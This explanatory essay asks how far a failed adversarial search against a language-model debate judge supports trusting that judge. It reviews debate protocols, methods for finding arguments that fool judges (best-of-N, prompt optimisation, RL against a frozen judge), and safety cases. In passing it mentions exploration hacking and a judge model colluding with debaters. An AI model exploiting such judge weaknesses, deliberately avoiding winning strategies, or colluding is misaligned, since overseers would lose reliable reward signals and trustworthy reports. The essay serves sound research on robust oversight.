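# What a failed adversarial search against a model judge shows about judge robustness

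## Debate judges and automated searches for arguments that fool them

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may know much less than either of them, decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI. The systems debate each other many times and learn to win, so they learn to give honest answers if those are the answers that win.

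In the basic version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. The first debater says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters don't have to list every fact about Alaska and Bali, because both want to win and will steer towards the point that decides the answer. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as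 an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Many recent experiments use an uneven version of debate in which one debater proposes an answer and the other attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, call the two players Alice and Bob. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on scores from another model.) Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is right. If a fraction r of the judge's votes goes to Alice, her reward is r and Bob's is 1 − r. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer. Bob's role is to make the training signal accurate, but that signal is the judge's decision, so a judge that is persuaded by a certain kind of bad argument will teach the debaters to produce it.

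### Why the judge is often a language model

Irving and colleagues had human judges in mind, but because human time is expensive, they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. Later researchers have mostly asked an existing language model to judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did so in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to cut costs and work faster, and their comparison of debate with simpler methods took about 5 million model calls over nine tasks of 128 questions each. Studies with human judges are far smaller. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recruited 30 people, kept 21 after a test phase, and used over a thousand hours of their time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments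 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and collected 507 decisions from humans and more than 75,000 from models.

Repeatability matters as much as price. A frozen judge, meaning a model whose weights no longer change, is not affected by fatigue or memory of earlier debates, so a tester can show it the same transcript fifty times, or two transcripts that differ in one sentence. An automated attacker also needs feedback after every attempt, and no panel of people could provide that a million times.

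A second reason to test a model judge is that models may do the judging in practice. In a blog post with the same title as the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), too much for a person to judge quickly. They expect developers to use each generation of AI to reward the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. The test would then measure the robustness of the actual judge. In most earlier work, the model judge stood in for a person, perhaps not very well. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised their human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker models mostly showed no comparable gain.

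### What counts as an attack

An attack is one or more arguments, optimised to win, that make the judge give a wrong verdict it would not otherwise have given. Many wrong verdicts are not caused by attacks.

Judges make mistakes even when nobody has searched for arguments that fool them. In one of Carro and colleagues' set-ups, Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates between two copies of a stronger model that the experimenters had prompted but not optimised. It picked the true statement about 79% of the time, and many of the questions it got wrong may simply have been hard for it. A tester can therefore claim a successful attack only if the judge decides the same question correctly after an ordinary debate.

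Verdicts also vary by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, shuffling which answer came first. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict, and on one question 56% did. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality, which makes flips more likely, and the models are old. Newer models are steadier, but their verdicts still vary. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine frontier models on borderline classification tasks and found that between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed after trivial edits, such as adding a string of random characters to the instructions.

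Small rates like these matter in a large search. If a judge misreads a harmless transcript one time in fifty, it will give about 40 wrong verdicts on two thousand harmless transcripts and about 20,000 on a million, with no attack among them. The remedy is to have the judge reread each suspicious transcript several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, it took an average of 11 readings for the majority to match the 50-reading verdict with 95% probability, and 15 on the least stable questions.

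The threshold for counting an argument as successful partly determines what the search can find. If the tester requires a majority of wrong verdicts, the search discards arguments that raise the chance of a wrong verdict from, say, 2% to 30%. A debater in training could still benefit from those arguments. In the 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each debate and used the average as the reward, so an argument that swung only two votes still increased the debater's reward.

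### Why the tester needs the answers

Khan and colleagues define persuasiveness as the judge's approval, which an automated search can maximise without knowing the right answers. Counting successful attacks does require the right answers, because a changed verdict may be a corrected one. The Meta researchers called a change "corrupting" if it moved away from the known label and "corrective" if it moved towards it. Most changes under pressure were corrupting, but some 30% to 44% were corrective, depending on the kind of pressure. Without the labels, a tester would have counted the corrective changes as successful attacks too.

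This is why so many of the experiments use mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Kenton and colleagues kept the reference answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results. The reference answers also need checking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, surveyed the available benchmarks and found most of them either too easy for current models or noisily labelled. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes dropping several datasets, including BigCodeBench and APPS, because of the quality of their answers. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, an attacker told to defend the "wrong" answer is defending the truth, and the tester records a successful attack each time the judge agrees.

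The drawback of using checkable questions is that debate is meant for questions nobody can easily check. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, takes as a working assumption that outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. A test of attacks requires someone to know the answer already.

A judge can also err in two ways, by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). When two debaters defend two fixed answers, a wrong verdict makes both errors at once. With a proposer and a critic, either error can occur alone. The proposer gains from false positives and the critic from false negatives, so a search that optimises only the proposer doesn't test for false negatives. Elasky and colleagues consider false positives more harmful in training because they teach a model that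 flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false negatives only withhold reward from good work.

Plain accuracy can hide either kind. If three quarters of the proposed solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 75% and is useless. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four possible outcomes. With TP for right answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, and FP and FN for the two errors, it is

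(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It equals 1 for a perfect judge and is near 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth.

### How researchers search for attacks

The simplest search is to prompt a capable model to argue for the wrong answer as persuasively as it can, sometimes letting it read the judge's replies and adapt. In the Meta study, a model that based each new challenge on the conversation so far changed between 62% and 91% of verdicts within ten turns, depending on the task. Unlike in a debate, no opponent answered the model. But a prompted model is limited to the skills it already has, and it may not use them fully. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test, and one of their players, instructed to mislead, at times revealed that instruction in its own argument.

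Best-of-N adds a selection step, in which the attacker samples N candidate arguments and keeps the one that the judge, or a stand-in for the judge, scores highest. Khan and colleagues used N = 16 and had a second model choose. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, uses the method as a cheap preview of training. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500, while judging the results cost about $3. A large pool also lets them calculate the effect of selection without sampling again. If n arguments are drawn with replacement from a pool of N ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the argument of rank r is selected with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With a pool of 50 and ten draws, the top argument is selected about 18% of the time, against 2% for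 a single random draw. But selection can only promote arguments that the model already produces, and nothing it finds on one question carries over to the next.

Prompt optimisation builds on earlier attempts by rewriting the model's instructions while its weights stay fixed. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) began with 35 strategy prompts, five in each of seven families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Debaters using these prompts competed before a model judge. After each round, the search dropped the worse half of the prompts and a language model wrote variations on the rest, for 20 generations. Keeping the families separate stops one successful style from crowding out the others. This helps in a search for weaknesses because a judge that resists one style may be fooled by another.

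The most intensive method is reinforcement learning (RL) against the frozen judge. After each batch of debates, the training algorithm adjusts the debater's weights to make winning behaviour more likely. Over many steps, the debater can learn behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown, and a trick that works on every question earns reward on every question. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The usual sign is that reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

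### A million transcripts and no attack

Sometimes, though, the search fails, meaning it uses up its budget without finding a confirmed attack. Suppose a tester takes a frozen judge and 500 questions with carefully checked answers, all of which the judge decides correctly after ordinary debates. An automated attacker gets 2,000 attempts at each question, always arguing for the wrong verdict, which produces 1,000,000 transcripts. At Arcadia Alignment's prices, and with one new debater call per transcript, the search would cost roughly $10,000, nearly all of it for the attacker. The judge occasionally gives a wrong verdict, but each time, the tester has it reread the transcript several times, and the majority verdict is right. None of the transcripts therefore counts as a confirmed attack.

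Someone reading that result might conclude any of the following:

1. This attacker, with this budget, does not beat this judge on questions like these.
2. Attacks on this judge are rare.
3. No attack on this judge exists: whatever a debater wrote within the rules, the judge would still decide correctly.

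## What debate guarantees require of a judge

What debate requires of its judge determines which of these conclusions would be enough. Theorists have proved that honesty wins at debate under certain conditions, but each proof depends on an assumption about the judge, usually a strong one. A failed search helps a developer only to the extent that it supports that assumption.

### A judge who is never wrong about small questions

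Irving and colleagues backed their 2018 proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems take to solve. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe the idea as recursion. The debaters split a hard problem into subproblems, pick one they disagree about, split that one too, and continue until the question is simple enough for the judge to answer directly. In one of their examples, an AI has written a large change to a company's software. The opposing debater claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function, the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library, the first cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check the version without reading the code.

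With perfect players, a debate of this kind lets a judge capable only of quick checks get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the solution takes. But the judge has to be right about the last question, because the debate follows a single path and there are no other answers to outvote a wrong one. The theory represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that always returns the correct answer. It also does not account for a message that stops the judge from weighing the reply, as a malformed file can crash a program, in which case the honest debater's rebuttal would come too late.

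Even a perfect judge does not guarantee a correct verdict. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the 2018 result requires the opponent to work out which subproblem contains the flaw, which may take far more computation than creating the subproblems did. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a standard test that a factor exists, but neither can find it, so Bob can only guess which interval to challenge. In the end the judge correctly confirms that some tiny interval contains no factor, and Alice wins. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge made no mistake, so a tester who sees a wrong verdict in a recursive debate has to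 check whether the judge or the opponent failed.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by letting an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the software example, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The method still assumes that the judge's answers are correct.

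### How much judge error prover-estimator debate can absorb

The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, goes back to recursion but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, about right or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the prime number example, Bob can spread a small probability of error evenly over the intervals, and Alice can't exploit this because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

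Human judgement enters only in the last round, where Alice's reward is

a × (J − p).

Here p is Bob's probability for the final claim, and J is 1 if the judge accepts that claim and 0 if not. The number a is +1 if Alice called the probability too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. Bob receives the negative of her reward. Suppose Bob's probability is 0.7 and Alice rightly calls it too high. If the judge rejects the claim, her reward is −1 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.7. If the judge wrongly accepts it, her reward is −1 × (1 − 0.7) = −0.3, which is lower by 1.

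The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected total reward of at least 1/ρⁿ over n rounds, where ρ measures how delicate her argument is. If each subclaim has at most a small probability p of being judged wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρp. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a four-round debate, the guaranteed reward is then 1/4⁴, or about 0.004. A judge who errs on 0.4% of the final questions could, in the worst case, eliminate that reward. The theorem doesn't account for such errors because it takes the judge's answers as the truth.

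The main theorem was also wrong in an earlier version because of how ρ was defined, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires less of Bob. He must understand the argument's structure well enough to sample subproblems that matter to the outcome, but he doesn't need to know whether Alice's answers to them are correct. The paper still treats the judge as an oracle, and its proof that no recursive protocol of this kind can do better applies only if human judgement is treated as a black box.

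### Worst-case error

For a given question and judge, let e(h, d) be the probability of a wrong verdict when the honest debater uses strategy h and the dishonest one uses strategy d. A strategy covers everything a debater might write in response to everything the other might write. The guarantee that debate needs, with some small tolerance δ, is:

there is an honest strategy h such that, for every dishonest strategy d that the rules allow, e(h, d) ≤ δ.

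The worst-case error is the smallest δ for which this holds. In other words, it is the highest probability of a wrong verdict that any allowed strategy can cause against the best honest strategy:

min over h of (max over d of e(h, d)).

The order matters because the honest debater must choose a strategy that works against all opponents. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice's strategy must succeed against every Bob, however much computation he uses. When Alice is dishonest, the order is reversed. For each Alice, some Bob must beat her on average over the questions, using not much more computation than she does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix Alice first, then construct that Bob by playing her repeatedly against herself.

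The following invented error rates show what a search can miss. The honest debater chooses one of two strategies and the dishonest debater chooses one of three, and neither can randomise.

| | Dishonest strategy 1 | Dishonest strategy 2 | Dishonest strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest strategy A | 2% | 3% | 60% |
| Honest strategy B | 5% | 40% | 6% |

Suppose a tester freezes an opponent that uses strategy A and lets an attacker search for ways to beat it. If the attacker finds only strategies 1 and 2, the tester sees error rates of 3% or less and reports a failed search. But the worst-case error is 40%, the lowest an honest debater can guarantee by committing to one strategy. If the honest debater could choose after seeing the dishonest strategy, the worst-case error would fall to 6%.

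A search against one fixed opponent can also make a judge look worse than it is. If the attacker finds strategy 3, the tester measures an error rate of 60%, although an opponent using strategy B would have held it to 6%. More often, the worry is that a skilled opponent makes a weak judge look better than it is by exposing every bad argument. Early in debate training the opponent may be less skilled, and both debaters keep changing afterwards. To learn about the judge, a tester therefore has to repeat the search with several opponents, including poor ones.

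### Errors in unknown places

No human or model is an oracle, so in 2025 Geoffrey Irving proposed a weaker assumption about human judges. He starts with a procedure that consults a person many times and combines the answers. The procedure can handle random errors by asking again, but the person will repeat systematic errors, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving assumes that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones.

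The protocol has to work wherever those errors lie, so Irving lets an adversary place them. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob first marks a set of questions with measure at most ε under μ. Whenever the procedure asks the person a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any other. If the person wrongly sides with Alice on certain questions, Bob can mark those and correct the answers. If Alice wins no matter which set Bob marks, her argument doesn't depend on the person being right about any particular ε-fraction of questions. If both have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has such an argument.

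Some true statements will lose under this rule. One reader of the proposal imagined replacing the person with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will stop. In a debate about a single program, Bob could mark every question that bears on it, since these are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Alice would then have to prove the answer without the oracle's help. Bob's set is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up, resetting it after each one. Testing the copy on random questions from μ would show whether it marks too many. But the copy would need to have thought through a great deal before being frozen.

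A tester who has the right answers can estimate ε by random sampling. Suppose μ gives equal weight to 10,000 questions and the judge is wrong on 20 of them, so ε is 0.2%. A random sample of 1,000 questions will contain about two of those 20, which gives roughly the right rate. But the sample won't show whether a debater can steer towards those questions, and the gain from steering can differ between two judges with the same ε. If the questions concern scattered facts that seldom come up, steering gains the debater very little. If they all involve one kind of claim that fits into almost any argument, a debater who ends half of its debates on such a claim will get a wrong answer in about half of all its debates.

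The size of this effect depends on how far the debaters depart from μ. If they ask each question at most K times as often as it occurs under μ, the judge errs on at most K × ε of the questions it receives. When ε is 0.2%, a K of 10 limits the error rate to 2%, but a K of 500 makes the bound uninformative because it reaches 100%.

Irving recognises that the distribution of questions could be the one people normally meet or the one trained debaters produce. Developers can observe the second by running trained debaters, but the debaters may concentrate on strange questions that people rarely meet and often get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then be weak evidence of a low error rate on the questions that decide debates.

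Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone would choose ε, since many of the questions have no known answers to check the person's against. Irving replied that where more effort makes people more accurate, and μ is known, testers could get some idea of ε by giving the questions to larger, more expert teams with more time. Irving also suggested that developers could raise ε until the protocol stops being useful for the work they want done, then lower it a little, but conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but the judge's actual error rate could be higher.

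### Juries

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols: A Call for Solutions* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) is about the same weakness. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and consider it crucial that judges withstand the worst claims an adversary can reach. They propose a jury of diverse judges as a remedy.

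A jury needs diverse judges because a majority vote corrects only the errors that most of them don't share. If three judges each err on 20% of questions, and their errors are independent, the majority errs on about 10%. With seven judges, the figure is about 3%. If all the judges err on the same questions, the majority errs on 20% however many judges there are. An adversary makes the need for diversity stricter, because it can search for questions that most of the jury gets wrong.

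Carro and colleagues tested juries by giving some model judges a true background belief about the topic and others a false one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Discussion didn't make these panels more accurate either. In the three-judge panels, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven drawn from several models, but those judges also had different assigned personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models. Among human judges, votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after.

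These are average-case results, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, because the debaters argued fixed statements and nobody optimised them against the jury. The results support using different models on a panel, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much harder the panel would be to attack.

### What a safety case asks for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The argument makes four claims. First, debate training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing strategy. Second, at that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most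 a small fraction of cases. Third, further training during deployment keeps that fraction small. Fourth, errors at that rate are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second step depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they ask for a limit on systematic error. When a model stands in for people, this means limiting both the people's error relative to the truth and the model's error relative to the people. They suggest measuring the first with trial debates on checkable questions, such as mathematics, but good results there may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. On those questions, testers can look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error has to be. The main worry about the model is that it might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.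 Buhl and colleagues would test whether it is capable of such deception, and they expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

The first step requires evidence that the debaters have tried the strategies that would earn high rewards. Researchers use the term exploration hacking for when a model avoids a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, and a debater might do this. One proposed check is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence she was not holding back. Another is to use best-of-N sampling on a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration would bring. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees of this kind.

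Anyone relying on a failed search has the same problem, because if the attacking model avoids arguments that would win, the search will fail and the judge will look robust. Better exploration isn't enough for safety. Buhl and colleagues note that it may not lead to better outcomes if the source of reward is bad. A debater that tries more strategies is also more likely to encounter the judge's mistakes.

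Since developers can't tell where the judge will fail, Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as the most harmful action available to the system. Safety then depends on how many such actions an unacceptable outcome would take. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each research run and errs on an average of 0.1% of them, or one per run. If sabotage takes 20 bad actions, at most one run in 20 can contain that many, however the errors are distributed, because otherwise the average would be above one. If a single bad action is enough, every run could be sabotaged. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to low-stakes settings, and even there they consider it weak with current techniques.

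### Existence, findability and rarity

The 2018 theorem and prover-estimator debate require a judge on whom no attack exists, at least for the small questions that end a debate. This requirement covers every argument the rules allow, including those no model has ever written, so one confirmed attack shows that a judge fails it. However many attacks have failed, proving that a judge meets it would take a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated set changes the verdict.

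A developer about to train debaters may need only the weaker claim that training won't find an attack, because an attack that no feasible search can find would not affect the training run. Whether training finds one depends on the debaters, the training method and the amount of computation, as well as on the judge. A failed search is direct evidence for the weaker claim if the search was at least as powerful as the planned training and the attacker was really trying to win. It is weaker evidence if the developer later trains a more capable debater or trains for longer.

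The safety case can hold even if attacks exist and the system finds some, as long as wrong verdicts are too rare to matter. To test this, the developer has to specify which debates count and how many errors are tolerable, then measure the error rate on a random sample. The sample has to come from debates held after training, because training can easily find an argument that is rare at first. Suppose a debater produces a winning but false argument once in 100,000 debates. A tester who samples 1,000 debates has about a 1% chance of seeing it. An RL run of a million debates would produce it about ten times even if its frequency never rose, and each win would make the debater more likely to use it again.

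## How much a failed search should change belief

A sample with a 1% chance of containing the winning argument tells a tester almost nothing when the argument doesn't appear. If the chance had been 99%, its absence would have meant a great deal. People who trust a judge because a search failed are relying on an argument like this:

1. If the judge had a weakness, this search would probably have found it.
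2. The search found none.
3. So the judge probably has no weakness.

The tester can check premise 2 against the search's records. The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which is a claim about detection power, the probability that a given search would find an attack if the judge had a particular kind of weakness. Detection power depends on both the search and the weakness, so one search can have high power against some weaknesses and none against others. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2004) stated the general principle that a test gives a good indication that an error is absent if it did not detect the error but very probably would have if the error were present.

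### From prior to posterior

Premises 1 and 2 can both be true and the conclusion still false, because the conclusion also depends on how likely a weakness was to begin with. Let v be the probability, before the search, that the judge is vulnerable, and let d be the detection power. A vulnerable judge survives the search with probability 1 − d. A judge with no weakness always survives, provided the tester never confirms a false attack. The total probability of a failed search is therefore

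v(1 − d) + (1 − v) = 1 − vd,

and by Bayes' theorem the probability that the judge is vulnerable, given that the search failed, is

v(1 − d) / (1 − vd).

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 judges are vulnerable, and a search with a detection power of 0.95 examines them all. The search misses 45 of the vulnerable judges, and the 100 sound judges also survive. So 45 of the 145 survivors, or 31%, are vulnerable. The table gives the result for other values.

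| Detection power d | Prior v = 0.5 | Prior v = 0.9 | Prior v = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Nobody knows the right value of v, the prior probability that a model judge has an exploitable flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward. That suspicion would justify a high v, in which case even a very good search that finds nothing leaves considerable doubt about the judge.

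The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through d. If each attempt had the same independent chance q of hitting on an attack, n attempts would give

d = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A tester whose search fails after a million attempts sees a million unsuccessful transcripts, whatever the value of q. If q is one in 100,000, that many attempts would almost certainly have led to detection. If q is one in a billion, d is only 0.001, and the failed search lowers a prior of 0.9 to 0.8999.

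Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report a long search with almost no detection power. They used RL to train a small model against judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. These judges read a single answer, not a debate. One judge accepted certain answers with no mathematics in them on more than 60% of problems. The model produced 76,800 answers in training without learning to exploit this weakness, because only five of them belonged to any of the 14 faulty types they tracked. When they first fine-tuned the model to give such answers occasionally, it learned to exploit the same judge in all three runs on hard problems. The judge was just as weak in both cases, but the model without this fine-tuning almost never tried the answers that would have fooled it.

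A tester can estimate this in advance for known weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting model produced each type of faulty answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, the type with the highest product took over first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that type in only six. For unknown weaknesses, neither rate is available.

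### Lost aircraft and missing fossils

Search planners have used the same arithmetic since the Second World War, when the mathematician Bernard Koopman helped the US Navy hunt submarines. The planner divides the sea into cells, gives each a probability of containing the object, and estimates the chance d that a sweep would detect the object if it were there. When a sweep of a cell with probability p finds nothing, that cell's probability falls to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), and the probability of every other cell is multiplied by 1/(1 − pd). In a search for a judge's weaknesses, the possibility that no weakness exists takes the place of the other cells.

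Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. After two years of failed searches, French accident investigators asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to map where the wreck was likely to be, taking the failures into account (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). Searchers using the map found the wreck after one week of underwater searching. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that, judging by the maps, an earlier search for the aircraft's acoustic beacons seems to have covered the crash site and missed the wreck. A planner who had given that search a detection power near 1 would have ruled out the right place. The successful team kept that area under consideration and used a different technology.

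The comparison with a judge is imperfect because the aircraft was certainly somewhere, whereas a judge might have no weakness at all. The planners could also spread the probability over a map of the sea, but nobody has a similar map of the possible arguments.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir recount that logicians since John Locke have treated the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. "Nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they do" resembles "large trials found no side effects, so the drug is probably safe", but the second is a decent argument because trials of a harmful drug would probably have revealed the harm. Inferring that a judge is robust from a failed search has the same structure, so the strength of the inference depends on the details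 of the search.

Elliott Sober, another philosopher of science, measures the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which requires no prior. If d is the probability that the search would succeed against a vulnerable judge, a failed search is 1/(1 − d) times as probable if the judge is sound as it is if the judge is vulnerable. The ratio is 2 when d is 0.5, 20 when d is 0.95 and 100 when d is 0.99. Sober's main example is the failure to find fossils of intermediate forms. If such fossils rarely form and people rarely find them, the ratio is barely above 1. Sober also discusses selection effects, for which the standard illustration is a fishing net with wide holes, which catches no small fish whether or not the lake contains any. Similarly, if an attacking model refuses to make certain kinds of argument, its failed search is no evidence about whether the judge is vulnerable to them.

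### Severe tests

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires more of a test than a high likelihood ratio. She holds that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. By the same reasoning, she argues that if a test had high power to detect an effect large enough to matter, failing to detect it is evidence that no such effect exists. A failed search tests the claim that a judge has no weakness of a given kind, and the severity of that test is d.

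Mayo and the Bayesians agree that the weight of a failed search depends on what it would have found if the judge were vulnerable, but they differ over the prior. Mayo doesn't assign probabilities to fixed facts, such as whether this judge is vulnerable, except in special cases where a real frequency lies behind them. After a failed search with a d of 0.95, she could call the claim that the judge isn't vulnerable well tested, while a Bayesian who started with a 0.9 probability of vulnerability would still put it at 31%. These statements are compatible because severity measures how well the search tested the claim, not how probable the claim is. A developer deciding whether to train debaters against the judge needs something like the posterior probability, and so has to commit to some v, perhaps based on how many earlier judges turned out to be weak.

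Mayo also warns against comparing a claim with only one of the ways it could be false. One white swan rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it's poor evidence that exactly 90% are white, because many other percentages are still possible. Similarly, a failed search may favour "no weakness" over "a weakness of this familiar kind" by 100 to 1 but give no evidence against unfamiliar kinds. The Bayesian formula accounts for this if d is an average over every kind of weakness the judge might have. Suppose a vulnerable judge is equally likely to have a weakness that the search finds 99% of the time or one that it never finds. The average d is 0.495, and a failed search lowers v only from 0.9 to 0.82. About 99% of the remaining probability that the judge is vulnerable comes from the weakness that the search can't find.

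Selective reporting is another point of dispute. If a team runs twenty searches with different settings and publishes only one that failed, Mayo would discount the result because this procedure would produce a favourable report for almost any judge. She criticises a common Bayesian test, the Bayes factor, for ignoring how the data were produced. A Bayesian who knows what the team did can reach the same verdict by calculating the probability of the report instead of that of the single search result. If the team publishes all twenty searches, the disagreement disappears, since one confirmed attack is enough to show that the judge is vulnerable.

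Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when people had strong reason to expect to find it. Geologists studying the distant past rarely have such expectations and still argue from missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are right to do so because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses. A weak search of a judge might be useful in the same way if it prompts the tester to ask whether the attacker was really trying or whether the scoring worked, but it gives the developer no reason to trust the judge in the meantime.

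### Measuring detection power with planted weaknesses

To estimate d, a tester can plant weaknesses and count how many the search finds. The tester makes copies of the judge, alters some of them so that each wrongly accepts some kind of bad argument, and checks that the alterations work. A team that doesn't know what was altered then searches all the copies with the same attacker, budget and scoring rule as in the real test. The unaltered copies are included so that the team can't succeed by reporting a weakness every time.

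Suppose the search recovers 34 of 40 planted weaknesses. The estimate of d is 34/40, or 0.85, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.94. Starting from a v of 0.9, a failed search of the real judge then gives

0.9 × 0.15 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.85) ≈ 0.57.

The probability that the judge is vulnerable is 0.73 at one end of the interval and 0.35 at the other. So a search that finds six in seven planted weaknesses can find none in the judge and still leave it more likely vulnerable than not. With a prior of 0.5, the same failed search would lower the probability to 0.13, or to 0.23 and 0.06 at the two ends of the interval.

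To get a single posterior that accounts for uncertainty about d, a tester can average over d. Only the mean of d matters, because the probability that a vulnerable judge survives the search is 1 minus that mean. If every value of d was equally plausible before the planted-weakness test, the mean afterwards is 35/42, or about 0.83, and the posterior is 0.60. Showing that d is very high takes many more planted weaknesses. To be 95% confident that d is at least 0.99, a tester would have to plant about 300 and recover them all.

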